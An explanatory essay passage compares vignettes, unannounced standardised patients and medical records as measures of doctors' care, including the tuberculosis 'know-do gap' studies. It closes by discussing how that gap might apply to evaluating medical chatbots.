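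*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) did this with 20 doctors at two US veterans' clinics. Each doctor had eight cases, and the score was the share of recommended steps the doctor carried out. John Peabody later led a larger study with 116 doctors, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004). Both studies also scored the medical records of the visits.

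| Study | Unannounced standardised patients | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, published in 2000 | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 116 doctors, published in 2004 | 73% | 68% | 63% |

Doctors' scores on the vignettes were within about five points of their scores with a patient in front of them and, if anything, slightly lower. Scores based on their records were lower still. Doctors don't write down everything they ask or do, so test cases built from records may leave out part of the consultation.

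Studies of tuberculosis care, by contrast, found that doctors managed the same case much better in a vignette than with a standardised patient. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes research in China and Delhi in which standardised patients reported a cough and fever that should make a doctor suspect the disease. Some weeks later, the same doctors were given the case as a vignette. In China, they were 47 percentage points more likely to choose a chest X-ray or sputum test in the vignette than with the standardised patient. The gap in Delhi was 62 points. Doctors also gave the standardised patients more unnecessary medicines than they said they would in the vignette.

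Researchers call the difference between what doctors know and what they do with patients the "know-do gap". *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports that most studies that combine vignettes with standardised patients find such a gap, and concludes that the doctors' poor performance in these cases can't be due to a lack of knowledge. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* treats vignettes as a valid measure of what doctors know but a much weaker measure of what they do.

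The American and Asian results are less contradictory than they look. The American score averages many steps of care for common conditions, while the tuberculosis score depends on a single yes-or-no decision by the doctor. The health systems also differ, and the doctors in the 2004 study knew that a standardised patient might visit during the coming year.

These vignettes were closer to a live test in which the doctor knew that the patient was pretending than to a fixed transcript. In the American study of 116 doctors, a computer took them through the normal sequence of a visit. In the Asian studies, a member of the research team played the patient and answered questions. The know-do gap is therefore better evidence of how performance changes between a simulated consultation and practice than of how it changes between a full case and a live test.

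### What carries over to models

A language model, too, may be able to explain that doctors should ask depressed patients about past elated moods, yet fail to ask the teacher about them. In paired tests, models do worse when they have to gather the information themselves, which is consistent with this gap between knowing and doing.

The size of the gap in doctors doesn't carry over to language models. Vignettes underestimated American doctors' performance by about five points and overestimated that of doctors in Delhi by 62 points on one decision, so there is no standard correction even among humans. The causes also differ. Language models don't skip questions because they are tired or behind schedule, as doctors may, but a company may give its product different instructions or a shorter turn limit than researchers used in testing.

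Doctors and models also differ in what changes between the test and practice. In the tuberculosis studies, doctors behaved differently in practice even though the patient's story was the same. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models didn't change, but people gave them less information than the written scenario did and often didn't use the advice. A doctor's know-do gap comes mostly from the doctor, whereas a model's may depend just as much on the patient.

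Unannounced standardised patients could consult the public version of a medical chatbot, using the same cases it had faced in a simulated test. This would show whether it asks the same questions in use. But standardised patients learn to tell their story consistently, so they don't forget details, play down symptoms or misunderstand questions the way ordinary patients do. To measure the effect of these behaviours, researchers need real patients and a clinician who assesses each one independently.
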